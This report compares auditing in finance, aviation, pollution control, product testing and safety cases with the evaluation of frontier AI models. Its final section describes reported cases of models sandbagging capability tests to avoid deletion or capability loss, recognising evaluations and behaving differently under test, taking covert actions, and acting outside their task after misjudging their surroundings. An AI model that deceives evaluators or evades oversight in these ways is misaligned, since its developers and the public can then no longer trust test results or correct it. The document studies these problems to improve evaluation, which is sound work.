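A standard formula shows how noise and bias combine. Let t be the true value, x one expert's estimate, and m the average estimate of all the experts. Each expert's error is

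x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

The first bracket is the expert's distance from the group, and the second is the error of the group as a whole. Squaring both sides and averaging over the experts removes the cross-term, because the distances from the group average sum to zero. What remains is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is m − t and noise is the standard deviation of the estimates.

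Suppose the true risk of fraud at an ordinary company is 40 on a scale of 100. Experts are right on average, but their estimates have a standard deviation of 15, so their mean squared error is 0² + 15² = 225. A rule that gives the company a score of 50 every time is always 10 points too high, but its mean squared error is 10² + 0² = 100, which is lower than the typical expert's.

At an unusual company, the true risk might be 80 because of a fact that the rule doesn't include. The rule still gives 50, so its error is 30² = 900. The experts notice the fact but disagree about how much it matters. Their estimates average 75 with a standard deviation of 20, so their error is 5² + 20² = 425, which this time is lower than the rule's.

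In Pincus's experiment, the questionnaire made the auditors' judgements more uniform, which would reduce noise. But when the case was unusual, it may have added more bias than the noise it removed.

Averaging also reduces noise. If four experts assess the ordinary company independently and their estimates are averaged, the noise halves to 7.5 and the error falls to about 56, which beats the rule. Averaging does not reduce bias, so if all four experts share a blind spot, the average will reflect it. Squared error counts an estimate 20 points too low the same as one 20 points too high, although in safety work the low estimate is usually more dangerous.

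Variation between experts is harmful when they give a verdict but useful when they search for a model's weaknesses. If two evaluators read the same evidence and one calls the risk low and the other high, at least one is wrong. Two red teams that try different attacks test more of the ways a model could fail than two that try the same ones. A procedure that makes red teams more alike could therefore make the search less thorough.

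Evaluators could measure the noise in their verdicts without waiting to learn who was right. In the tests at the two financial firms, managers wrote realistic case files, and staff independently assessed two to four of them over about half a day, without knowing that the exercise was about consistency. In a similar test for AI, a dozen evaluators could receive the same safety argument and evidence, and each could estimate the probability that the model has crossed the developer's threshold. Wide disagreement would show how much a developer could gain by shopping for an evaluator, though even close agreement wouldn't show that the evaluators were right.

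### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in 101

The World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical safety checklist is probably the most famous example of a written procedure that worked. It has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Some items check simple facts, such as whether the team has counted the sponges. Others make people talk to each other. For example, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes the critical steps to come.

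*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compares patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical checklist. The study followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its management. The researchers told each leader where the hospital's practice was weak, visited every site and helped with training. Even so, only 56.7% of patients received all six safety measures that the researchers tracked, up from 34.2%.

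A larger test later came from Ontario, which required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes in the three months before and the three months after the checklist was introduced at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

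The Ontario result doesn't rule out a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which excludes a reduction close to the one in the first study, where deaths fell by nearly half.

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals completed the checklist without really using it. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported compliance of 99% or 100%. The surgeon and safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted those figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The province didn't require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals had some kind of educational programme or special intervention. Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths fell only among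 patients whose checklist was complete, but staff may skip a checklist when a patient is in trouble, so this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit.

The other explanation is that the checklist was never as effective as it first seemed. Neither study had a control group, and people may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. The hospitals also started from different levels of risk. At the four sites in high-income countries in the first study, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

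We can't determine from the two studies how much each explanation contributes. They do show that a high rate of completed forms can bring little measurable improvement, and that good results from a closely supported trial may not continue once use is mandatory. If a few committed AI evaluators do excellent work with a standard like AEF-1, a regulator shouldn't expect the same from everyone it later forces to use it.

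### Fixed factors and an open conclusion

People who assess whether an offender will become violent have long argued over whether to rely on formulas or judgement. Statistical tools add up points for facts such as age at first offence and convert the total into a risk level. These tools are now central to the field, but Harris, of the University of Texas at San Antonio, argues that using them well still takes clinical judgement and skill.

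Structured professional judgement is a compromise between checklists and expert judgement. The Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments in Correctional Settings* (2013) covers tools of this type, such as the HCR-20, which lists 20 factors about a person's history, present condition and future circumstances. The assessor must rate every factor against written definitions, then decide which ones matter for this person and how they might combine to produce violence. Finally, the assessor judges the risk to be low, moderate or high. No total score determines this judgement, so one factor can outweigh the other 19.

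Rating each factor before reaching a conclusion prevents an assessor from forgetting one, and lets a colleague see where two assessments diverged. Assessors who gave the same ratings but reached different conclusions disagree about how much weight each factor deserves, while those whose ratings differ disagree about the facts or the definitions. Someone evaluating an AI model could rate access, elicitation effort and signs of evaluation awareness in the same way before deciding what a low score means.

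Structured judgement still requires people to combine the factors in their heads, which is the step they do worst according to Meehl's evidence. Boritz and Timoshenko blamed the same step for some of the failures of fraud checklists. A formula is therefore better where somebody has shown that it predicts the outcome. Structured judgement makes more sense where nobody has, or where cases differ so much that fixed weights would soon be wrong. Both conditions currently hold for verdicts about whether a frontier model is safe.

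### Which conditions hold in AI evaluation

None of these studies involved AI models, so applying their results to AI evaluation requires inference. Four conditions seem to explain most of the differences between the results.

Rules are more useful when similar cases recur. An insurer prices thousands of similar policies, so it can check a formula against the results and correct it. Frontier models offer less repetition, because developers release few of them and each may differ from the last in ways that matter. But a single evaluation may involve grading thousands of transcripts and configuring hundreds of similar runs. Rules suit this work well, and they free experts from tasks that people do inconsistently.

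Expert judgement is more reliable when feedback is quick, because experts can learn from it. Kahneman and colleagues point to chess and driving, where people who practise for years in a predictable environment, with immediate and clear feedback, become skilled and largely agree. A red-teamer who tries a jailbreak finds out within seconds whether the model answered, which is a good reason to trust an experienced red-teamer's sense of which attack to try next. There is much less reason to trust the same person's sense that a model poses little catastrophic risk, because feedback on that judgement may take years or never arrive, and a team that missed a flaw learns of it only if somebody else finds it. Experience will still make evaluators more confident in such judgements, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

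Checklists work best against known failures. Surgeons sometimes leave sponges in patients, and AI evaluators sometimes test the wrong version of a model or tune prompts on the final questions. Preventing these mistakes shouldn't be left to memory. A checklist can't include dangerous behaviour that nobody has seen yet, except through a general instruction to look for surprises.

A fixed, public test is less useful against an opponent who can adapt to it. A fraudulent manager can prepare the documents that auditors usually request, whereas nobody is trying to defeat a nurse's count of surgical sponges. According to Chui, auditors mostly ask whether the paperwork supports a transaction, while fraud specialists ask whether the transaction really happened, since a perfect paper trail may be part of the deception. In Chui's experiment, 85 accounting students assessed fraud risk better after being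 instructed to think like fraud specialists, even though the instructions didn't give them a longer checklist. The experiment did not test working auditors.

This last condition holds strongly in AI evaluation, where attackers, developers and the model itself can all adapt to a known test. Common checks can be weak even when nobody has deliberately evaded them. NC State's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* reports that the comparisons auditors use most often are worse at identifying fraud than some they use less often.

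Rules that require unpredictability can still help against an opponent who adapts. A US commission recommended that every financial audit include forensic procedures, among them surprise counts of cash and inventory. The rule requires the surprise, and the auditor decides when and where it happens. An AI testing agreement could likewise reserve a fixed share of the testing days for tests that the developer doesn't know about in advance.

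## What audits in other sectors teach about procedure and judgement

Experiments isolate one judgement at a time, but in a working audit somebody also has to hire and pay the auditor and decide what to do with the result. Other sectors have decades of experience with such arrangements, including several well-documented disasters.

### Financial auditing

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) explains that in the US, a private nonprofit writes the accounting rules that companies follow. Another nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), writes the rules for auditors and inspects their work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, oversees both.

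The auditing rules require judgement as well as procedure. Franzel (2013), then a PCAOB board member, quoted the standard to a meeting of accounting academics: "Due professional care requires the auditor to exercise professional skepticism." This means having a questioning mind and assessing the evidence critically. The requirement is hard to enforce because an inspector can see from the files whether the auditor obtained a contract, but not whether the auditor doubted it. Franzel also told the academics that many of the deficiencies regulators find appear to come from too little scepticism, according to Accounting Today's *Audit Regulator Stresses Professional Skepticism*.

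Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after keeping debts off its books in specially created partnerships. A precise accounting rule allowed a company to leave such a partnership out of its accounts if, among other conditions, outside investors supplied at least 3% of the partnership's capital. Enron designed partnerships around that rule. The Powers Report, a 2002 investigation for Enron's board, found that one of the most important partnerships didn't meet even the 3% condition.

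Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had plenty of room for judgement but a strong financial reason to keep its client happy. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid the firm $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Logothetis, the PCAOB's current chairman, puts more weight on how Andersen was run. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he recalls that Andersen's partners had gained stronger personal financial incentives and its local offices more independence. Even when people in the firm knew the right accounting answer, it didn't reliably prevail.

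Logothetis compares this with Adelphia, another scandal of the early 2000s. The SEC alleged that Adelphia's audit firm correctly flagged the company as risky and brought in a special reviewing partner. A checklist would have recorded both steps as complete, but according to the SEC, the extra review was not an effective check on the final audit.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that for three years its auditor, EY, had not asked a Singapore bank directly about large sums that Wirecard said it held there, and had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. Asking the bank is among the most routine steps in an audit. A junior auditor with a checklist and the authority to insist on every item might have exposed the fraud years earlier.

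### Box-checking and the PCAOB's deficiency rates

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 in response to the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Only two of its five board members may be accountants, and it gets most of its money from a fee on public companies and brokers, as a board member explains in the PCAOB's *In the Arena*. Audit firms therefore don't choose or pay their inspector.

The PCAOB (2007) used its inspections to report on how auditors look for fraud. According to CFO, a finance magazine, auditors often documented their thinking about fraud just by ticking items on standard checklists, and inspectors wanted evidence that the auditors had done the work. Hamilton (2007) adds that the board considered checklists useful but thought that applying the auditing standard mechanically was unlikely to be very effective at detecting fraud.

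The PCAOB later became more positive about checklists. In a 2015 speech, *The State of Audit Quality*, its head of inspections credited new checklists and practice aids with helping to reduce deficiencies at some firms, provided auditors used them with judgement, supervision and scepticism. PCAOB staff interviewed 156 partners at the six largest US firms for *Insights on Culture and Audit Quality* (2024), which reported that firms with more standardised processes, tools and templates appeared to have fewer deficiencies.

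Six firms are too few to establish a cause. The finding may also be partly circular, because standard templates produce tidier files and inspectors judge audits largely from those files. Some partners also feared that junior staff would never learn the basics, because firms increasingly send routine tests to service centres, often abroad. One said that new staff would never see cash testing, the work that mattered at Wirecard.

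The PCAOB's main published measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates, which the PCAOB published in August 2026.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
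|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). If the earlier trend had continued, the four largest firms would have had a combined rate of 14% to 17%. Kramer calculates that chance alone would produce a fall as large as EY's only about once in 6,000 times.

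That rules out luck, but the PCAOB picks audits to inspect largely by risk, so the mix it inspected may have changed. Kramer suspects that the regulator has grown lax, but admits that this is speculative. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's improvement but has said nothing about this larger one. Firms can also challenge draft findings before publication, and those challenges are secret by law.

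Evidence from abroad slightly supports the suspicion. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators for 2025 showed a slight rise in the share of inspected audits with findings. But its figures cover other countries' regulators, and US firms may really have improved.

Even an accurate deficiency rate would not show how many company accounts are wrong, because an auditor can collect too little evidence about accounts that happen to be correct. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit profession, counts only one restatement of accounts among the 312 audits in the latest reports, but that count leaves out any fraud that nobody has found.

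Logothetis wants PCAOB inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and to use individual audits mainly to see how the system works in practice. In Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors*, he offers aviation as a model. He says the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks an airline's maintenance records and internal processes rather than picking 30 or 55 of its planes to inspect.

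### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Commercial aviation has an excellent safety record, but its worst recent failure involved too much trust in a manufacturer's internal process. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA certifies new aircraft against fixed, detailed regulations, but for much of the work it lets authorised employees of the manufacturer decide on its behalf whether the design complies. Brundage and colleagues say that Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself.

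Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames the aircraft's two crashes on faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, Boeing's lack of transparency and grossly insufficient FAA oversight. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the regulations. The investigators took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate, because the aircraft had met them and still crashed.

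Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports a House committee's finding that FAA management overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". As at Andersen, the experts lacked the authority to enforce their judgement.

Brundage and colleagues cite an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees perceived "undue pressure" and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal obtained the results of the 2016 survey, and its article, which appears on a pilots' forum as *From WSJ*, shows that the second question was narrower. Of the more than 500 employees who had answered by late November, 29% were worried about consequences if they reported potential undue pressure, rather than a safety problem. More than 80% were confident that procedures existed to deal with excessive pressure.

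Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* puts the share who felt potential undue pressure at about one in three, somewhat below the 39% figure, and reports that respondents worked on a range of airliners. The survey is therefore evidence about Boeing's system of delegation as a whole, not the 737 MAX in particular.

Boeing later commissioned an outside survey of just over 1,000 engineers in the same role, and 71% responded. About 24% had some concern about retaliation for reporting interference, an improvement on 2019, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. In AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, the Harvard professor who ran the survey said that around 20% of employees at a typical large multinational report such fears.

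By that comparison, Boeing's culture looks only somewhat worse than normal, but even a normal level of fear is a serious problem among people who act for the regulator. A Senate Commerce Committee document describes an engineer who had to run engine tests for the FAA while preparing the same engines to pass them. Even a brave and honest engineer should not be in that position. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

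### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on who should hire and pay auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required its more polluting factories to have regular outside audits. Auditors measured pollutants in each factory's smoke and waste water and reported the readings to the state regulator. This required little judgement, since the regulator had set the limits and the auditors only had to record measurements. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

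The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff returned to some factories unannounced to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

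Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented or adjusted them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors taking part.

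More honest audits led to less pollution as well as more accurate reports. Factories under the new system cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

The experiment shows that a fixed method is little protection when the auditor has a reason to misreport the result. The auditors already knew how to take a reading, so a more detailed measurement manual would not have helped. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because it combined several: random assignment removed the auditor's fear of losing the client, central payment removed the client's control over the fee, and repeat checks made lying risky.

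### Product testing

Product testing probably has the most standardised methods of any sector here. A standard for an electrical plug can specify how hard to pull the cable, how hot to make the casing and how many times to repeat each test. Two laboratories that follow it should get the same result. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing organisation, began with products of this kind, and its safety mark now appears on about 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues.

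Accreditation bodies check the laboratories. Under the main international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must show that it has competent staff, calibrated equipment and valid methods. Laboratories also routinely take part in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same item and compare results. Kahneman and colleagues ran a similar consistency test on professionals at financial firms, and AI evaluators could do the same by having several teams score the same transcripts.

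The European Union requires more outside checking for riskier products. Manufacturers of most products that need the CE mark can declare compliance themselves, but they must test against the relevant standards, keep technical records and accept legal responsibility. For riskier products, an accredited outside organisation called a notified body must review the design or the manufacturer's quality system, and sometimes test the product. National authorities can inspect products on sale and order recalls.

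When tests are fixed, a dishonest manufacturer knows what to prepare for, as Volkswagen showed when it programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before inspections by its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, which announced its visits in advance. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

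In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test medical devices, though they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court later held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, a finding the company disputed. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

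### Penetration testing

Bank regulators have standardised penetration testing without choosing the attacks. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. Both test whether a financial institution can withstand a realistic attack on its live systems.

Under TIBER-EU, a small control team inside the bank agrees the scope with the authorities, including which critical functions to test. Almost nobody else at the bank knows about the exercise, so its defenders react as they would to a real attack. Separate specialists study who might attack the bank and how. The testers turn that research into scenarios and spend at least 12 weeks trying to carry them out.

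TIBER-EU specifies the stages, roles, testers' qualifications and minimum duration, but the testers decide how to get in. If they get stuck at the outer defences, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working password, so that the test still covers what an attacker could do inside. The report must record this help. The test has no pass mark. Afterwards, attackers and defenders review the exercise together, and the bank writes a plan for repairs.

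Much of this would suit AI red-teaming. A leg-up is similar to the special access OpenAI gave UK AISI, and recording it lets readers judge how far the test departed from a real attack. Twelve weeks is far longer than most outside evaluators get before a release.

These schemes have had no public scandal comparable to Enron, but this is weak evidence that they work, because banks and regulators keep the detailed results secret. Outsiders can't compare the findings with later break-ins or tell a demanding tester from a lenient one. The bank also usually hires and pays the testers, as Gujarat's factories hired and paid their auditors, but the regulator is involved from start to finish, which probably makes it harder to arrange a lenient test.

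### Safety cases and the Nimrod Review

Some industries have moved from detailed rules towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under detailed rules, an inspector might check that a wall is the required thickness. In a safety case, the operator might claim that a fire in the compressor room can't reach the control room, argue that the wall between them will hold for longer than the fire can burn, and provide test results for the wall. The regulator then judges whether the evidence supports the argument.

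The UK adopted safety cases for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every installation submit one, and regulations followed in 1992. Operators had to identify their own major hazards and show how they controlled them. Detailed rules tend to fit older designs, and an operator who has met them all may stop looking for other dangers. A safety case makes the operator responsible for finding those dangers.

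In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because escaped fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The safety case that BAE Systems had recently prepared for the Ministry of Defence should have identified this danger but did not.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the hazard. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems finished its work with more than 40% of the hazards still "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

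Everyone involved could have exercised judgement, but hardly anyone did. The ministry had asked for an argument about safety and received a large set of documents that only resembled one. Haddon-Cave didn't want to abandon the method, but his review recommended calling the documents "risk cases", to discourage people from assuming the conclusion. It also recommended that they be shorter, easier to understand and written by people who know the aircraft.

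A regulator could turn some of this into rules, for example by requiring reviewers to list every open hazard on the first page, but it would be much harder to require them to be curious. METR's critical review of Anthropic's argument about automated research shows that an outside reader can take the job seriously.

### Who sets the criteria, chooses the methods, pays and checks

| Sector | Who sets the criteria | Who chooses the methods | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
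|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial audits | Standard-setters, under the SEC | The auditor, within PCAOB standards | The audited company | The PCAOB |
| 737 MAX certification | The FAA | Boeing, with FAA agreement | Boeing, which employed the delegates | The FAA |
| Gujarat, old system | The state | The state | The factory | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, new system | The state | The state | A central fund | Staff who repeated measurements |
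| Riskier products in the EU | EU law and technical standards | Mostly the standards | The manufacturer | National authorities |
| TIBER-EU tests | The authorities, with no pass mark | The testers | The bank | The authorities |
| Nimrod safety case | The Ministry of Defence | BAE Systems | The ministry, which operated the aircraft | QinetiQ, as adviser |

Failures occurred under both prescriptive and discretionary systems. In Gujarat, the method was almost entirely fixed, yet auditors reported false numbers. Andersen had wide discretion and went along with its client. BAE Systems was free to choose its argument for the Nimrod's safety, but the argument it made was poor. Certification of the 737 MAX combined detailed regulations with expert judgement, but managers could overrule the experts.

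In every failure, the audited party or the operator of the system under review paid for the work. But the same is true of most audits that go well, so a list of famous disasters can't show how much payment raises the risk. Gujarat is the only case with a proper comparison group, so it deserves the most weight. The method and criteria stayed the same there, but changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors made a large difference to what they reported.

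This is a reason to be strict about how AI evaluators are appointed and paid, and about repeat checks, even where they need freedom in how they test. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. That body would need to publish enough about its inspections for outsiders to tell whether audits had improved or inspectors had become more lenient. Kramer could not tell which was the case from the PCAOB's latest figures.

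## Where lessons from other sectors fail to transfer to AI

The reforms in Gujarat worked partly because a chimney emits the same smoke whoever measures it, so a repeat measurement could expose a false reading. An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, and a second test can then give the same wrong result. Unlike the older sectors, AI also has fast-changing products, few past disasters, an almost unlimited range of uses, a very small audit market and no agreed safety standard.

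### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. O’Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how this can distort two kinds of test. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform. On a test of behaviour, it may act more honestly or cautiously than it would in real use.

Sandbagging has already happened in experiments. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note that threatened high-scoring models with deletion. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 also sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities.

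Apollo tested GPT-5.5 in a context suggesting that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. On two versions of a question-and-answer test, the model scored 100% with and without this incentive. On a third test, it scored 99.6% with the incentive but showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of samples, compared with 0% without the incentive. In some samples with the incentive, the model called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval". OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was its first model not to sandbag on any of these Apollo tasks.

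The correct answers are good evidence that GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag under these conditions. The awareness figures make it harder to extend that conclusion to situations the model would believe are real. The contrast between 52% and 0% suggests that the incentive made the model suspect a test. This is a problem because Apollo can't test for sandbagging without giving the model some reason to do it. The figures don't show that GPT-5.5 would have sandbagged if it had suspected nothing.

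The samples without clear signs of awareness are somewhat reassuring. Only 0.4% of all answers on the third test were wrong. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without such signs, the model would have answered about 99.2% of those samples correctly (1 − 0.4/48).

However, a model can recognise a test without writing that down. O'Brien cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) draw on UK AISI's pre-release testing to report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models, including informative visible reasoning, are weakening.

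One experiment shows that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning while it worked on tasks that gave it a chance to act covertly, for example by concealing information. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) uses this result to argue that outside evaluators need the same tools as a developer's own staff, including ways to suppress a model's internal representation of being tested. Apollo evaluates models for all the frontier developers, so it would benefit from this access. Its argument is still sound, because nobody could have run the o3 experiment just by sending the model questions and reading its answers.

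Models don't always behave better when they think they are being tested, and they are often wrong about whether they are. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study in which six models voiced suspicion of a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes studied from real use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. UK AISI has warned that in earlier security incidents, some models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking real-world actions outside their task.

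Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions software by measuring exhaust on the road, where the engines ran differently than in the test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, uses the case to show that a company can adapt to a test rather than to its purpose. The paper adds that an AI model can do this without anyone designing the deception, so investigators may find no guilty engineer and no suspicious line of code.

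The closest thing to a road test for an AI model is sampling what it does in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, recommends this in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, objects that sampling doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Sampling is also less efficient for models than for cars, because a dirty engine pollutes on most journeys while a model might misbehave very rarely. If a model misbehaves in one session in 10,000, evaluators need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and they still have to notice it.

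A fixed, recognisable test cannot reliably certify how a model behaves, because the model may act differently when it knows it is being tested. This evaluation awareness affects capability tests less, since a model that builds a working exploit has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. Low scores on those tests are harder to trust. Evaluators therefore have reason to rely on judgement when they design scenarios and interpret good behaviour, but they can still make it a rule to always check for signs of awareness and report how often they found them.

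That report may retain little of the original finding. Apollo found more evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra and, according to the news site Transformer, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

### No agreed line for "safe enough"

A financial auditor has to be reasonably sure that the accounts contain no material error, meaning one that would probably matter to an investor's decision, but doesn't have to find every error. If a company earns $100 million and its auditor sets the threshold at $5 million, a $50,000 mistake in travel expenses needs little attention, while a $20 million error in sales could change the auditor's opinion. Setting the threshold takes judgement, but the auditor can at least add up the errors in dollars.

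AI evaluators have no common unit for comparing the risks indicated by a jailbreak that took six hours, a high score on a biology test and an occasional lie, and no agreed limit on the total risk. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) contrasts this with nuclear energy, which has recognised international safety guidelines.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer sets a danger threshold when no validated one exists. In one new biology test, the model predicts how single mutations affect the function of a human protein and is scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. OpenAI set a preliminary danger threshold of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that the choice was difficult. Astra scored 0.40. On an older test of viral-vector design, it scored 0.528 against a threshold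 of 0.600. Nobody has shown that the danger begins at 0.60 rather than 0.50, so the second result is much less reassuring than the first.

A threshold stated in words leaves even more to judgement. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity by developing working exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In tests by the outside evaluator Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts then saw the model break into the official release of a hardened browser and take control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, but someone with only Irregular's results could reasonably have decided that it didn't.

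Reaching the threshold also didn't settle whether OpenAI could release the model. The threshold required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership judged that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company will hold off on further scaling if its ability to monitor models falls below a certain level, but Transformer points out that this level is unclear.

Without accepted criteria, an evaluator can't honestly give a clean opinion as a financial auditor does, and for now has to rely on judgement. Evaluators can still borrow the practice of fixing the criterion before seeing the results, and it would help if somebody other than the developer had to agree to it. A poorly justified threshold that a developer published in advance is better than one it chose afterwards, because critics can at least see when the developer changes it.

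### Certificates for models that have changed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. A bank's penetration test under TIBER-EU lasts at least 12 weeks, so one that started on the day of the first release would still have been running when the second came out. The filters, tools and harness around a model can change even faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

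A financial auditor's opinion covers a past year, and nothing the company does later changes what it earned in that year, but people want an AI evaluation to predict what a model will do next month. Aircraft certification also concerns future performance, but aircraft designs change slowly enough for a regulator to review significant modifications.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding should state the conditions under which it holds, and should lapse automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met. Suppose an evaluator finds that a set of filters blocks all known jailbreaks for a particular model. If the developer retrains a filter, the finding lapses until someone repeats the test. Gasser and colleagues point to a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI, in which the maker gives the US Food and Drug Administration a plan that specifies future changes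 and how it will validate them.

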